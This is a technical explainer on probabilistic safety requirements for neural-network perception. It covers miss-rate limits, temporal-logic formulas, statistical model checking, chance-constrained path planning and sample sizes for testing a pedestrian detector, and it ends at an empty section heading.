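# Probabilistic Requirements for Machine Perception and Statistical Model Checking

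## What a probabilistic requirement on perception states

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, for example that a pedestrian is ahead or a runway sign is on the left. A neural network now often does this work in cars, aircraft and trains. It learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it makes mistakes. A misdetection (also called a miss or a false negative) occurs when the component fails to report a relevant object that is present. A probabilistic requirement limits how often this may happen.

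Showing that a system keeps to the limit is a separate task, and one way to do it is statistical model checking. Engineers run the system, or a simulation of it, many times, check each run against the requirement, and use the share of failed runs to estimate how often the system would fail in general. The formal languages for such requirements are older than the networks. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the first work dates from the 1980s and dealt with randomised algorithms, while work on communication networks, safety-critical systems and robots came later.

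### Why "detect every pedestrian" fails

SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its published safety case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), includes an absolute requirement that the recognition component "shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios" once the radar estimates that an object is less than four seconds from collision. A trained network will almost certainly violate this requirement in some scenario. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model seems unlikely in any real application. Better training and network design can reduce part of the error, but not the part that comes from images so ambiguous that two people would label them differently.

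Checking the rule is no easier than meeting it. A component that misses no pedestrians in a million test images could still miss one in the next image. A mathematical proof would have to cover all images, but existing proof methods can handle only networks with few neurons or changes to few input dimensions. The proof would also need a definition of which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian, which nobody can write down. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls this last difficulty the "semantic gap" between what designers implicitly want from a component and the explicit conditions they can state.

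So engineers ask for a low probability of failure. It may seem odd to speak of probability at all, because a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same image, as Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out. The chance lies in which image comes next:

probability of failure = sum over all images x of (1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability that x occurs)

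The second factor is the operational distribution, which describes the situations the system encounters in use and how often each occurs. Bensalem and colleagues give the same formula and equate it with the "probability of failure on demand" in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. A miss rate therefore depends on both the network and its conditions of use. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If a tenth of its encounters happen at night, its overall miss rate is 3.8%. If half of them do, the same network's miss rate is 11%.

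### Which misses count, and per what

SMIRK's developers turned their absolute rule into several numerical limits. The simplest is that the false negative rate shall not exceed 7% for pedestrians within 50 m. This limit covers only pedestrians who are upright, on or close to the road, and less than four seconds from collision. The permitted conditions are rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Occlusion does not arise because the simulated world contains nothing for a pedestrian to stand behind. A requirement for city streets would have to state how much of a person must be visible before failing to detect them counts as a false negative.

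Distance is a crude test of relevance. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, predict the paths of the vehicle and of each object. They treat an undetected object as safety-critical if it and the vehicle would come closer than a safety distance within 1.1 times the braking time. For a car at 20 m/s that can decelerate at 8 m/s², the prediction covers 2.75 seconds. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², it covers 5.5 seconds, so more objects become relevant. Standard scores such as recall, the share of present objects that the detector finds, give a distant parked car the same weight as a child in the vehicle's path. These scores also depend on what counts as a detection. Benchmarks divide the area shared by the detector's box and the annotated box by the total area the two cover. Pascal VOC sets the threshold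 for this ratio at 0.5 and KITTI at 0.7, so a box with a ratio of 0.6 counts as a detection only in Pascal VOC.

A rate also needs an exposure unit, such as a frame, an encounter with an object, a demand on the system, an hour or a mile. Pai's example, a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign, uses several. Aviation guidance allows failures of minor severity at a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis of the system allocated 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. An average flight meets two signs, so this is halved to 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The camera sees each sign in twelve images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. Pai shows that the network may then miss the sign in up to a tenth of images. At that rate, the binomial formula gives a probability of about 5×10⁻⁵ for seven or more misses in twelve images,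 well below the limit. The same detector therefore has a permitted miss rate of 0.1 per image and 0.0002 per taxi operation, which differ by a factor of 500.

That calculation treats the twelve responses as i.i.d. samples, meaning samples drawn independently of each other from one fixed distribution. Successive video frames are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene, and whatever hides the sign from the network in one frame probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where a sign missed once is missed in all twelve images, the chance of failure is 0.1. Pai concedes that the frames are identically distributed but not independent, and defends the assumption as a way to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on real, dependent sequences. This approach is reasonable only if they test the limit per taxi operation as well as the limit per image, because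 a network can meet the per-image limit and still exceed the limit per operation.

SMIRK also requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, no pedestrian within 80 m goes undetected in more than 20% of the frames, or one frame in five. A detector that missed each frame independently with probability 0.07 would miss two or more frames in about 4.2% of sequences, about four times the 1% allowed. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% per frame or lower to comply.

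By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the failures are not independent or nobody can establish that they are.

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

If an aircraft passes two signs and misses each with probability at most 2×10⁻⁴, it misses at least one with probability at most 4×10⁻⁴, whether or not the misses are independent. Halving the budget was therefore safe. But adding the probabilities can give a loose bound. Over 200 frames with a miss probability of 0.01 each, the sum is 2, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1.

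### The probability and the confidence

SMIRK's 7% limit does not say how sure the developers must be that the detector meets it. A finite test can mislead: a poor detector may happen to draw easy images. The demand on the evidence is a second number, and a complete claim carries both:

*With confidence at least 99%, the detector misses at most 7% of the pedestrians it encounters within 50 m on clear rural roads.*

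The 7% describes the detector, and only a better detector can lower it. The 99% is the reliability of the test procedure, which would give a correct bound at least 99 times in 100 if engineers repeated the whole test many times on fresh samples. More samples can raise this figure without changing the detector. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on the automatic design of control policies, gives the general form: if a suitable sampling procedure ends without finding a failure, then with confidence at least 1−δ the probability of failure is at most ε.

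The required probability and the confidence level are easy to confuse, since both appear as percentages near 0 or 100. The 99% in SMIRK's requirement on sequences is a probability over sequences, not a confidence level. Pai also warns that some machine-learning texts call ε the "accuracy" and δ the "confidence", words that have other meanings in aircraft certification.

### Writing the requirement as a formula

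Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "detected in time". Its formulas apply to a run (or path), which is one execution of the system written as a sequence of states. Each state has labels such as *detected* or *collision*. The formula F *detected* ("eventually") is true of a run if some state in it has the label *detected*, and G *detected* ("always") is true if every state has it. Formulas can also include a time bound, so F≤5 *detected* means "detected within five steps". The operator U ("until") requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

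A probability needs a model of how runs arise. The simplest is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, where the next state depends only on the current one. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) adds to temporal logic an operator P that bounds the probability of a run satisfying a formula:

P≥0.999 [ F≤5 detected ]

The formula means that the object is detected within five steps with probability at least 0.999. Suppose a chain has two states, *undetected* and *detected*, and a pedestrian stays undetected for another frame with probability 0.25. The probability of five misses in a row is 0.25⁵, just under 0.001, so the formula is true. Now suppose that one pedestrian in a hundred wears clothing that raises their probability of staying undetected in each frame to 0.9. The average probability of a miss in the first frame rises only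 from 0.25 to 0.2565, but the probability of detection within five steps falls to about 0.993, so the formula is false.

The placing of P matters when a requirement has a condition. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, worked with the aerospace company RTX on 21 requirements for a perception system that serves aircraft during taxiing, take-off and landing. One of them, with its variable renamed, is

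P≥1 [ G ( incursion ⇒ P>0.9999 [ F≤10 incursionDetected ] ) ]

or: at every moment when something has intruded on the runway, the system detects it within ten time steps with probability above 0.9999. Suppose the engineers had put the 0.9999 at the front, around the whole sentence. If an incursion occurs in one run out of 20,000, a detector that never detects anything satisfies that version, because 99.995% of runs contain nothing to detect. Mavridou and colleagues place the probability after the condition to avoid such empty success. English is no safer. Another of the 21 asks in words for a probability "greater than 0.99%", which is less than one in a hundred, while its formula has 0.9999. Confirming that the formulas matched the intended meanings took about 30 hours of discussion with RTX.

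A Markov decision process (MDP) can model uncertainty whose probabilities are unknown. It is a Markov chain with added choices, and a strategy is a rule for making them. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid that, if it chooses to go east, moves there with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put. Engineers can also use choices to represent parts of the environment whose probabilities they do not want to guess. For example, the model can leave open whether the pedestrian walks in sun or shade at each step, with a miss probability of 0.25 in sun and 0.5 in shade. According to *The P operator*, a page in the manual for the PRISM verification tool, a P formula in an MDP must hold under every strategy. The worst strategy keeps the pedestrian in the shade, where the chance of detection within five steps is 1 − 0.5⁵,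 about 0.969.

PCTL measures time in discrete steps. CSL (continuous stochastic logic), which dates from the late 1990s, extends it to continuous-time Markov chains, where events occur at given rates after random, exponentially distributed delays. With time in seconds, the formula P≥0.999 [ F≤0.5 detected ] means that the object is detected within half a second with probability at least 0.999. If detection is a single event with rate λ, the probability that the object is still undetected after t seconds is e^(−λt), so the formula requires λ to be at least about 13.8 per second. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that engineers tend to use continuous-time chains when they want the rate of failure over a stated period.

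Signal temporal logic (STL) drops the labels and works on measured quantities. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe its building blocks as comparisons of a real-valued signal with a threshold, joined by temporal operators that carry explicit time intervals. SMIRK must place a pedestrian to within 50 cm at distances up to 80 m. With d for the distance and e for the position error, both in metres, this becomes

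G[0,60] ( d ≤ 80 ⇒ e ≤ 0.5 )

or: at all times during the first 60 seconds, if the pedestrian is within 80 m, the position error is at most half a metre. STL also gives a margin, called robustness. If the pedestrian stays in range and the largest error is 0.4 m, the run satisfies the formula with 0.1 m to spare. Plain STL contains no probabilities; extensions such as chance-constrained STL, which planners use around uncertain obstacles, attach a required probability to the conditions.

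### Computing the probability or sampling it

Probabilistic model checking takes a Markov chain or MDP and a formula, and calculates the probability numerically, as in the hand calculation above for two states. The answer holds for every run of the model and, in an MDP, for every strategy. For perception, the weakness is that somebody must build the model and supply its transition probabilities, usually by measuring the network's errors. If the chain is missing a state, as in the unusual clothing example, the answer is precise but wrong. Large models also exhaust time and memory.

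Statistical model checking (SMC) needs only runs of the system, each of which either satisfies the formula or does not. A statistical test uses many runs to decide whether the probability of satisfying the formula reaches the required threshold. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, stress that the system only has to be executable, so the real network can run inside a simulator without equations describing it. The test may reject a system that meets the requirement or accept one that does not. The tester sets a limit in advance on the probability of each error, and lower limits require more runs. More runs are also needed when the true probability is close to the threshold, so the tester specifies a narrow band around the threshold, called the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable.

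Younes and Simmons introduced the method in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002) and called it probabilistic in two senses, because both the property it checks and the result it gives are probabilistic. In *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* (2006), they explained that they cannot guarantee a correct answer and can only bound the probability of an incorrect one. Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha extended the approach to black-box systems, where the tester has a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot collect more. Legay and Delahaye report that Younes later found an error in that solution and proposed another. The black-box case matters for road data because a tester who cannot add runs also cannot choose the error probabilities beforehand.

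SMC cannot directly handle choices that the model leaves open. The simulator needs some rule for choosing between sun and shade, for example, and the result then holds for that rule. SMC works best for formulas with a time limit, because a run must end before it can be judged. The usual tests also assume i.i.d. runs. Fresh simulations with independently drawn starting conditions satisfy this assumption, but consecutive frames from one drive do not.

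### The component and the vehicle

SMIRK's top requirement is that the car shall begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The limits on miss rates apply to one component of the car. Bensalem and colleagues want verification at both the system and component levels, because analyzing a component in isolation can overlook risks that arise from its interaction with the rest of the system.

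*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) separates the two with a model in which accidents depend on perception and on the driving policy, the software that decides how to act. For a single hazard, the arithmetic is

P(accident) = P(miss) × P(accident if missed) + P(detection) × P(accident if detected)

In one of its studies, the safety of the whole vehicle depended mainly on how often the policy failed after a timely and correct detection, a rate of 10⁻⁶ in some experiments and 10⁻⁵ in others. Accidents from perception failures were too rare to matter much because they required both perception and policy to fail on the same hazard. This finding depends on the input numbers. If a car misses one hazard in a thousand and hits half of those it misses, misses alone cause 5×10⁻⁴ collisions per hazard, fifty times as many as a policy that fails once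 in 100,000 correct detections.

Fewer misses can also make a vehicle more dangerous. A detector that reports a pedestrian on weak evidence will miss few pedestrians but will make the vehicle brake for many that do not exist. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but ghost braking as the harder one to control, since a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed and has no chance to counteract a sudden false stop. The aircraft system's fairly generous error budget also depends on a human. Its pilots look for the signs themselves and the alert only backs them up, which is part of the reason a missed sign ranks as minor.

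## Planning around obstacles with uncertain positions: chance-constrained signal temporal logic

A vehicle that plans its own path must rely on estimates of where obstacles are. Its perception component might report a gap of 12 m to a parked van, with a standard deviation of 2 m, when the vehicle must keep 8 m clear. A Gaussian error has no upper limit, so no path can guarantee the 8 m clearance. The planner can only require that clearance with a stated probability, which is called a chance constraint. Between 2015 and 2018, three papers combined chance constraints with signal temporal logic (STL) so that a planner could handle timed tasks such as "reach the depot within 60 seconds and stay 8 m from every obstacle on the way". The planner uses the STL formula while choosing the path.

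### Where the probability goes

Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, attach a probability to each atomic condition. In their probabilistic signal temporal logic (PrSTL), a condition has the form

P( λ(xₜ) < 0 ) > 1 − εₜ

Here xₜ is the vehicle's state at time t, and λ is a function whose coefficients come from perception and are therefore random. A negative λ means that the vehicle is safe. For a given plan each condition is either true or false, and the usual operators ("and", "or", "always", "until") join the conditions as in plain STL. For the parked van, over twenty time steps, the requirement could be

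G[1,20] ( P( gap ≥ 8 ) ≥ 0.95 )

*Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and colleagues, 2018) also uses chance constraints as the atomic conditions of its logic, C2TL. The probability operator can enclose several linear inequalities at once, for example to state that the vehicle lies beyond at least one face of a box-shaped obstacle. Jha and colleagues keep the temporal operators outside the probability operator because perception describes a single instant, while a mission's deadlines and order are usually certain.

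In both logics, a condition and its negation can each meet the same required probability. For example, "x is positive with probability at least 0.2" and "x is non-positive with probability at least 0.2" are both true if each outcome has probability 0.5. A planner that allows for this needs two yes-or-no variables per condition. Jha and colleagues prove that the two statements cannot both be true when the required probability exceeds one half, as it does in any sensible safety requirement, so one variable is enough.

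In *Control with Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, Yoo and Belta (2015) attach the probability to a whole formula, including its temporal operators, as PCTL does. Their logic is also called PrSTL. For "always", they multiply the probabilities that the condition holds at each step. For "eventually", they multiply the probabilities that it fails at each step and subtract the product from one. If a drone's chances of seeing a target in four successive steps are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, it sees the target at least once with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.988.

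This is exact only for independent steps, and nested formulas can make it inexact even then. One of Yoo and Belta's examples requires a sighting in each of two four-step windows that share three steps. Multiplying the two window probabilities, 0.988 and 0.976, gives 0.964, whereas counting the shared steps once gives 0.969. They leave cases without conditional independence to future work.

The requirement's guarantee depends on where the probability appears in the formula. A plan that only just meets the 95% condition at each of twenty steps satisfies the formula for the van, however the errors at different steps are related. If the errors are independent, the van keeps its distance throughout the run with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the estimate is off by the same amount at every step, that probability can be as high as 95%.

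### From a probability to a margin

Checking a chance constraint generally means integrating over a probability distribution for every path the planner considers, which is too slow. Gaussian errors remove the integral. Let the true gap D be Gaussian with mean d (the estimate) and standard deviation σ, let r be the required gap, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then

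P( D ≥ r ) = Φ( (d − r) / σ )

The constraint demands that this be at least 1 − ε. Since Φ always increases, applying its inverse to both sides preserves the inequality:

(d − r) / σ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

d ≥ r + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × σ

The last line is deterministic. The planner adds a margin of Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) standard deviations to the required gap and then treats the estimate as if it were exact. For a required probability of 95%, the multiplier is 1.645, so the estimated gap must be at least 8 + 1.645 × 2 = 11.3 m, and a plan with an estimated gap of 12 m passes. The same plan fails at 99.9%, because the multiplier rises to 3.09 and the estimate must be at least 14.2 m. An estimate of 12 m is two standard deviations above the required gap, which supports a probability of at most 97.7%.

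The same step works for the faces of an obstacle in two or three dimensions. Each face is a line or plane whose coefficients perception estimates with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a vehicle at position x (with a constant 1 appended for the offset), the weighted sum that decides which side of the face it is on is again Gaussian, and the constraint becomes

μᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × ‖Σ^(1/2) x‖ ≤ 0

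The second term is the margin, which varies with the vehicle's position. When ε is below one half, the inequality is a second-order cone constraint, a convex type for which fast solvers exist. The problem stops being convex when the vehicle can pass the van on either side, because the average of a path on the left and a path on the right runs through the van. The planner then needs a 0/1 variable for each such choice, and the search can grow quickly as choices are added. Sadigh and Kapoor identify a fragment of their logic that uses only "and" and "always" and needs no such variables.

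### Sharing a risk budget over a run

Conditions on single steps can still guarantee safety over the whole run. If the risks at each step add up to 0.01, then by Boole's inequality the run is safe with probability at least 99%, whether or not the errors are independent.

Splitting the 0.01 evenly over twenty steps allows 0.0005 per step. The multiplier rises to 3.29, and the estimated gap to the van must be at least 14.6 m at every step, compared with 12.7 m if a single step could use the whole 0.01. Much of that caution is unnecessary, because steps where the van is far away get the same allowance as steps where it is close. If the vehicle comes close in only two steps, the planner can allow 0.0045 in each of them and divide the remaining 0.001 among the other eighteen. The close steps then need a gap of 13.2 m. The others need 15.7 m, which doesn't restrict the plan if the vehicle is 30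 m away during those steps.

Jha and colleagues automate the division of risk. Their planner starts with equal shares and finds the path that minimizes the objective. It then takes part of the unused risk from constraints that don't need it, shares it among the constraints that limit the path, and solves again. It stops when the objective improves by less than 1% or when it can't reallocate any more risk. On a map with a total risk of 0.01, four rounds took 119 seconds and gave a path 6% shorter than the one with equal shares, because the vehicle could pass closer to the obstacles.

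Boole's inequality can overstate the risk. Jha and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact for independent constraints. It is exact when no two violations can occur together. For two independent violations with probability 0.01 each, the probability of at least one is 0.0199 and the sum is 0.02, so the difference is negligible. The overstatement is large when the errors are correlated, as they are when one wrong estimate of the van's position affects every step.

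It also grows with the number of steps. If the planner cuts the same drive into 2,000 steps instead of twenty, each gets a risk of 0.000005 and the van must appear at least 16.8 m away, although nothing on the road has changed. The method fails in continuous time, which has infinitely many instants. Ma, Liu and colleagues avoid summing the risks of individual steps in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). They calculate a tube around the planned path that contains the robot's whole path with, say, 99.99% probability, then enlarge every obstacle and shrink every goal region by the width of the tube. If the plan satisfies the formula with these altered regions, the robot's actual path satisfies the original formula with at least that probability. A feedback controller steers the robot back towards the plan, which keeps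 the tube narrow enough for a path to exist.

A four-legged robot using the method completed its task in all 50 trials. This is encouraging, but 50 trials are too few to confirm a success rate like 99.99%, since a robot that fails one run in twenty would still complete 50 in a row about 8% of the time. The tube covers disturbances to the robot's own motion, and the method assumes that the regions the robot must reach or avoid are known. Errors in an obstacle's estimated position would need a further margin.

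### What the planners did in simulation

Sadigh and Kapoor tested their method on a simulated quadrotor and a simulated car, using the optimisation tools Yalmip and Gurobi. Each planning step took less than two seconds on a laptop-class processor. In one test the quadrotor had to take off, fly under a ceiling and land, while a classifier learned the ceiling's position from sensor readings. The quadrotor had to stay in the region classified as safe with probability 0.95. At first the classifier placed the ceiling too high, so the planned path went through the real ceiling. New readings corrected the estimate every 0.03 seconds, and the quadrotor reached its goal.

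The car had to turn right at a red light while another car approached. When the planner treated the other car's speed as exactly known, the car turned first. With a standard deviation of 0.4 on that speed and a required probability of 0.8 per condition, the car waited. Both tests demonstrate single manoeuvres, without failure rates.

Jha and colleagues counted how often their planned paths led to collisions in simulation. In the first test, a vehicle had to cross a map with uncertain walls and an obstacle in the middle. Planning took 4.1 seconds, against 25.2 seconds for an earlier method. They then drew 10,000 random versions of the walls and obstacle and checked whether the planned path hit anything. With a permitted risk of 0.01 there were 8 collisions, a rate of 0.0008, and with a permitted risk of 0.001 there were none. In a second test, a car passing a truck that might change lanes,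 the permitted risk was 0.015 and the simulated rate was 0.0004. The plans were much safer than required, as expected from a method that rounds the risk up. However, the random walls came from the same Gaussian distributions that the planner had assumed, so these trials check the mathematics but not whether a real detector's errors follow such distributions.

A third test compared the method with a planner that estimates risk by simulating many runs. A car had to enter the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle, with a permitted risk of 0.0001. Given about the same time as the new method, four seconds, the simulation-based planner produced a path that exceeded the permitted risk. Its running time rose steeply as the permitted risk fell, because rare collisions take many runs to find. The new method's running time barely changed, because lowering the permitted risk ε changes only one number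 in each constraint. When Jha and colleagues made the uncertainty about the oncoming car's speed ten times larger, their planner let that car pass first.

Yoo and Belta's drone had to keep finding three moving targets over a 70-minute mission, choosing each minute whether to go left, right or straight on. There are 3⁷⁰ possible paths, or about 2.5 × 10³³. Their planner keeps only the ten most promising paths at each stage, so it is not guaranteed to find the best path, but it took an average of 2.94 seconds per decision. Without this pruning, it had produced no answer after five hours.

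### Weighing how bad a violation is

A chance constraint treats a gap of 7.9 m and a collision at full speed as the same event. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) shows the consequences with an invented example. A car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 m ahead. If it holds its speed, a pedestrian steps out and is hit with probability 0.001. If it slows gently, some pedestrians think it is giving way and the probability rises to 0.01, though at a lower impact speed. The severity of a collision is measured by the square of the impact speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle braking.

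A chance constraint with a limit of 0.001 accepts the car that holds its speed and rejects the one that slows down. Expected cost also favours holding speed, at 0.225 against 1.75. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, can reverse the order. Over the worst 0.1% of outcomes the average is 225 for the car that holds its speed and 175 for the one that slows, so slowing is better. Over the worst 1% the averages are 22.5 and 175, and holding speed is better again. CVaR therefore takes severity into account, but somebody still has to choose the share, and here that choice decides the manoeuvre. (Hard braking and swerving within the example both avoid the collision entirely, at the expense of comfort or lane keeping.)

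The example also lets the pedestrians react to the car, which the earlier planners did not. The distribution of the error may then depend on the car's plan, as it does not for the parked van, and a planner that ignores this could estimate the risk of slowing down at a tenth of its true value.

Risk-based versions of STL, such as the one in *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), replace the probability in each atomic condition with a risk measure. With CVaR at the 95% level, the average gap in the worst 5% of cases must be at least 8 m. For a Gaussian error, this requires a margin of 2.06 standard deviations instead of the 1.645 for the chance constraint, so the van must appear at least 12.1 m away. The plan with an estimated gap of 12 m passes the 95% chance constraint but narrowly fails the CVaR constraint.

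### Objects that the detector missed

These margins apply only to objects that the detector has reported. If it misses a van, the planner has no estimate, standard deviation or constraint for it, and may drive through the spot where the van stands. For example, a detector might miss 2% of parked vans, and the planner might keep its distance from the rest with probability 99.9%. If the planner always drives through the positions of the missed vans, the chance of a violation per van is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. That is 21 times the permitted 0.1%, and increasing the margin cannot bring it below 2%.

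The planner would need a separate existence probability for places where the detector reports nothing. Bayes' rule supplies one. If an obstacle stands in a given place with probability q before the camera looks, the detector misses it with probability m, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, then

P( obstacle | nothing reported ) = qm / ( qm + 1 − q )

With m = 0.02 and q = 0.01, the result is 0.0002, which is within a budget of 0.001. On a street where q is 0.1, the result is 0.0022, which exceeds that budget. The same detector and the same empty image therefore justify different plans depending on how common obstacles are. The planner cannot apply the 2% miss rate again after a second empty frame, because misses in successive frames are not independent.

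Yoo and Belta's drone estimates position in this way. Its camera model includes a probability of missing a target in view, so an empty image lowers the belief that the target is there without reducing it to zero. In one simulated search, the drone had a suspect in view after 10 minutes but failed to detect him. It kept searching and found him after 29 minutes. Yoo and Belta assume, however, that the number of targets is known in advance. If the suspect is not in view, he must be somewhere else, whereas a road may have any number of pedestrians, including none.

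Other work covers parts of the gap. Sadigh and Kapoor's quadrotor classifies points in space as free or occupied, so it needs no list of detected objects, but its first path still went through the ceiling. Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues plan around landmarks whose class and position are both uncertain (*Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*). This helps when the detector mistakes one kind of object for another, but the planner cannot account for an object that never enters the map. Jha and colleagues do not address the question, since their method requires probabilistic guarantees about perception as an input.

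### When the reported error is wrong

The margin is a multiple of the reported standard deviation, so it is too small if the detector understates its uncertainty. If the detector reports 2 m and the true figure is 3 m, the 99.9% margin of 6.2 m is only 2.06 true standard deviations. The chance of coming too close is then 2%, twenty times the permitted risk. A constant bias can raise the risk by a similar amount. If the detector places every van 2 m too far away, the chance is about 1.8% even if the reported 2 m standard deviation is correct.

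The shape of the distribution matters too. Sadigh and Kapoor argue that approximate methods can fit a Gaussian to many other distributions, but a fitted Gaussian may match the typical errors and still understate the rare large ones, on which a 99.9% margin depends. Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems*, drop the Gaussian assumption. Their margin holds for every distribution with the given mean and covariance, and its multiplier is √((1 − ε)/ε). Applied to the van, this gives much larger distances:

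| Rule for the margin | Estimate needed at 95% | Estimate needed at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian error, chance constraint | 11.3 m | 14.2 m |
| Gaussian error, CVaR | 12.1 m | 14.7 m |
| Any error distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m | 16.7 m | 71.2 m |

Requiring 71 m of estimated clearance to ensure 8 m of actual clearance is impractical for city driving. The robust margin is practical at 95%, but for higher probabilities the planner needs more information about the errors than their mean and variance. The robust rule also relies on the reported variance being accurate. If the true standard deviation is 3 m instead of 2 m, the violation probability at an estimated clearance of 71.2 m can reach 0.22%, more than twice the limit.

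Frequent updates can correct a wrong estimate, as they did for the quadrotor, if they arrive while the vehicle can still change course. Tumova and colleagues describe planners that also seek better measurements. In their example, a robot's sensors work well in light regions and badly in dark ones. The planner predicts how each path will affect the uncertainty about the robot's position and chooses a detour through the light before passing the obstacles. A related requirement keeps the robot in one region until its uncertainty is small enough and slows it whenever the uncertainty is large. Both the detour and this requirement depend on a sensor model that predicts larger errors in the dark. Conformal prediction relies less on such a model because it sets the error bound from mistakes measured on labelled data. The emergency-braking case later tests how well this works on video.

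## Testing a pedestrian detector against a miss-rate limit: how many samples are needed

A planner's safety margin cannot protect a pedestrian whom the detector never reports, so developers also need a reliable estimate of how often it misses people. Suppose a hypothetical detector is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, a limit of 10⁻³ per encounter. In each encounter, one pedestrian comes within range, and the detector either reports them in time or misses them. The testers record n encounters, run the detector on the recordings and count the misses.

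In this example the encounters are i.i.d. samples from the operational distribution. Counting encounters instead of frames makes independence more plausible. If the true miss rate is p, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P( k misses in n encounters ) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n encounters are the misses.

### Estimating the rate within a fixed margin

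The most direct approach is to report the share of encounters that were misses, with a margin of error ±ε. In 1959 Okamoto proved that the observed share exceeds the true rate by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction. To keep the total chance of an error this large below δ, the testers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula is also named after Hoeffding, who proved a more general version. For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it gives 18,445 encounters. A margin of ±0.001 requires 1.84 million, because dividing the margin by ten multiplies the sample size by a hundred.

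Suppose the testers collect the 18,445 encounters and find 18 misses. The observed rate is just under 0.001, and the bound puts the true rate between 0 and 0.011. That range includes both a perfect detector and one that misses eleven times as many pedestrians as the limit allows. Even the ±0.001 margin would leave a range of 0 to 0.002. A useful margin has to be a fraction of the rate itself. By the formula, estimating a true rate p to within a fifth of its value takes about 46/p² encounters, or 46 million when p is 0.001.

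The bound requires so many samples because it must hold for every possible miss rate, including 50%, where the observed rate varies most. It doesn't take into account that the observed rate varies much less when the true rate is low. With 18,445 encounters, the observed miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.0037 if the true rate is 50%, but only 0.00023 if it is 0.1%.

### The exact interval

Clopper and Pearson's interval works directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the miss rate at which 18 or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which 18 or more would have that probability. For 18 misses in 18,445 encounters the interval runs from 0.00058 to 0.00154, which is far narrower than the range of 0 to 0.011 from the same data. Software calculates both ends from the beta distribution:

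lower end = B( δ/2, k, n − k + 1 )
upper end = B( 1 − δ/2, k + 1, n − k )

where B(q, a, b) is the value below which a beta-distributed variable with parameters a and b falls with probability q. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend this interval over the Okamoto bound. They calculate that it achieves a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence with 9,701 samples in the worst case, about half as many. The worst case is an observed rate of one half, and rates near zero take far fewer.

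The requirement sets only an upper limit, so the testers can put the whole 5% error allowance on the upper side. The detector may then miss at most 11 of the 18,445 pedestrians. A detector whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit would miss 18 on average, and the allowed number has to be lower than that to give 95% confidence.

Many textbooks give a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations. It can be badly wrong when misses are rare. If the true rate is 0.001 and the test has 1,000 encounters, there is a 37% chance of seeing no misses. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the interval contains only the value 0. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 63% of the time. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checking tools. Of the eight tools that estimate probabilities from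 a fixed number of runs, three default to a method without a valid guarantee.

### How many encounters without a miss

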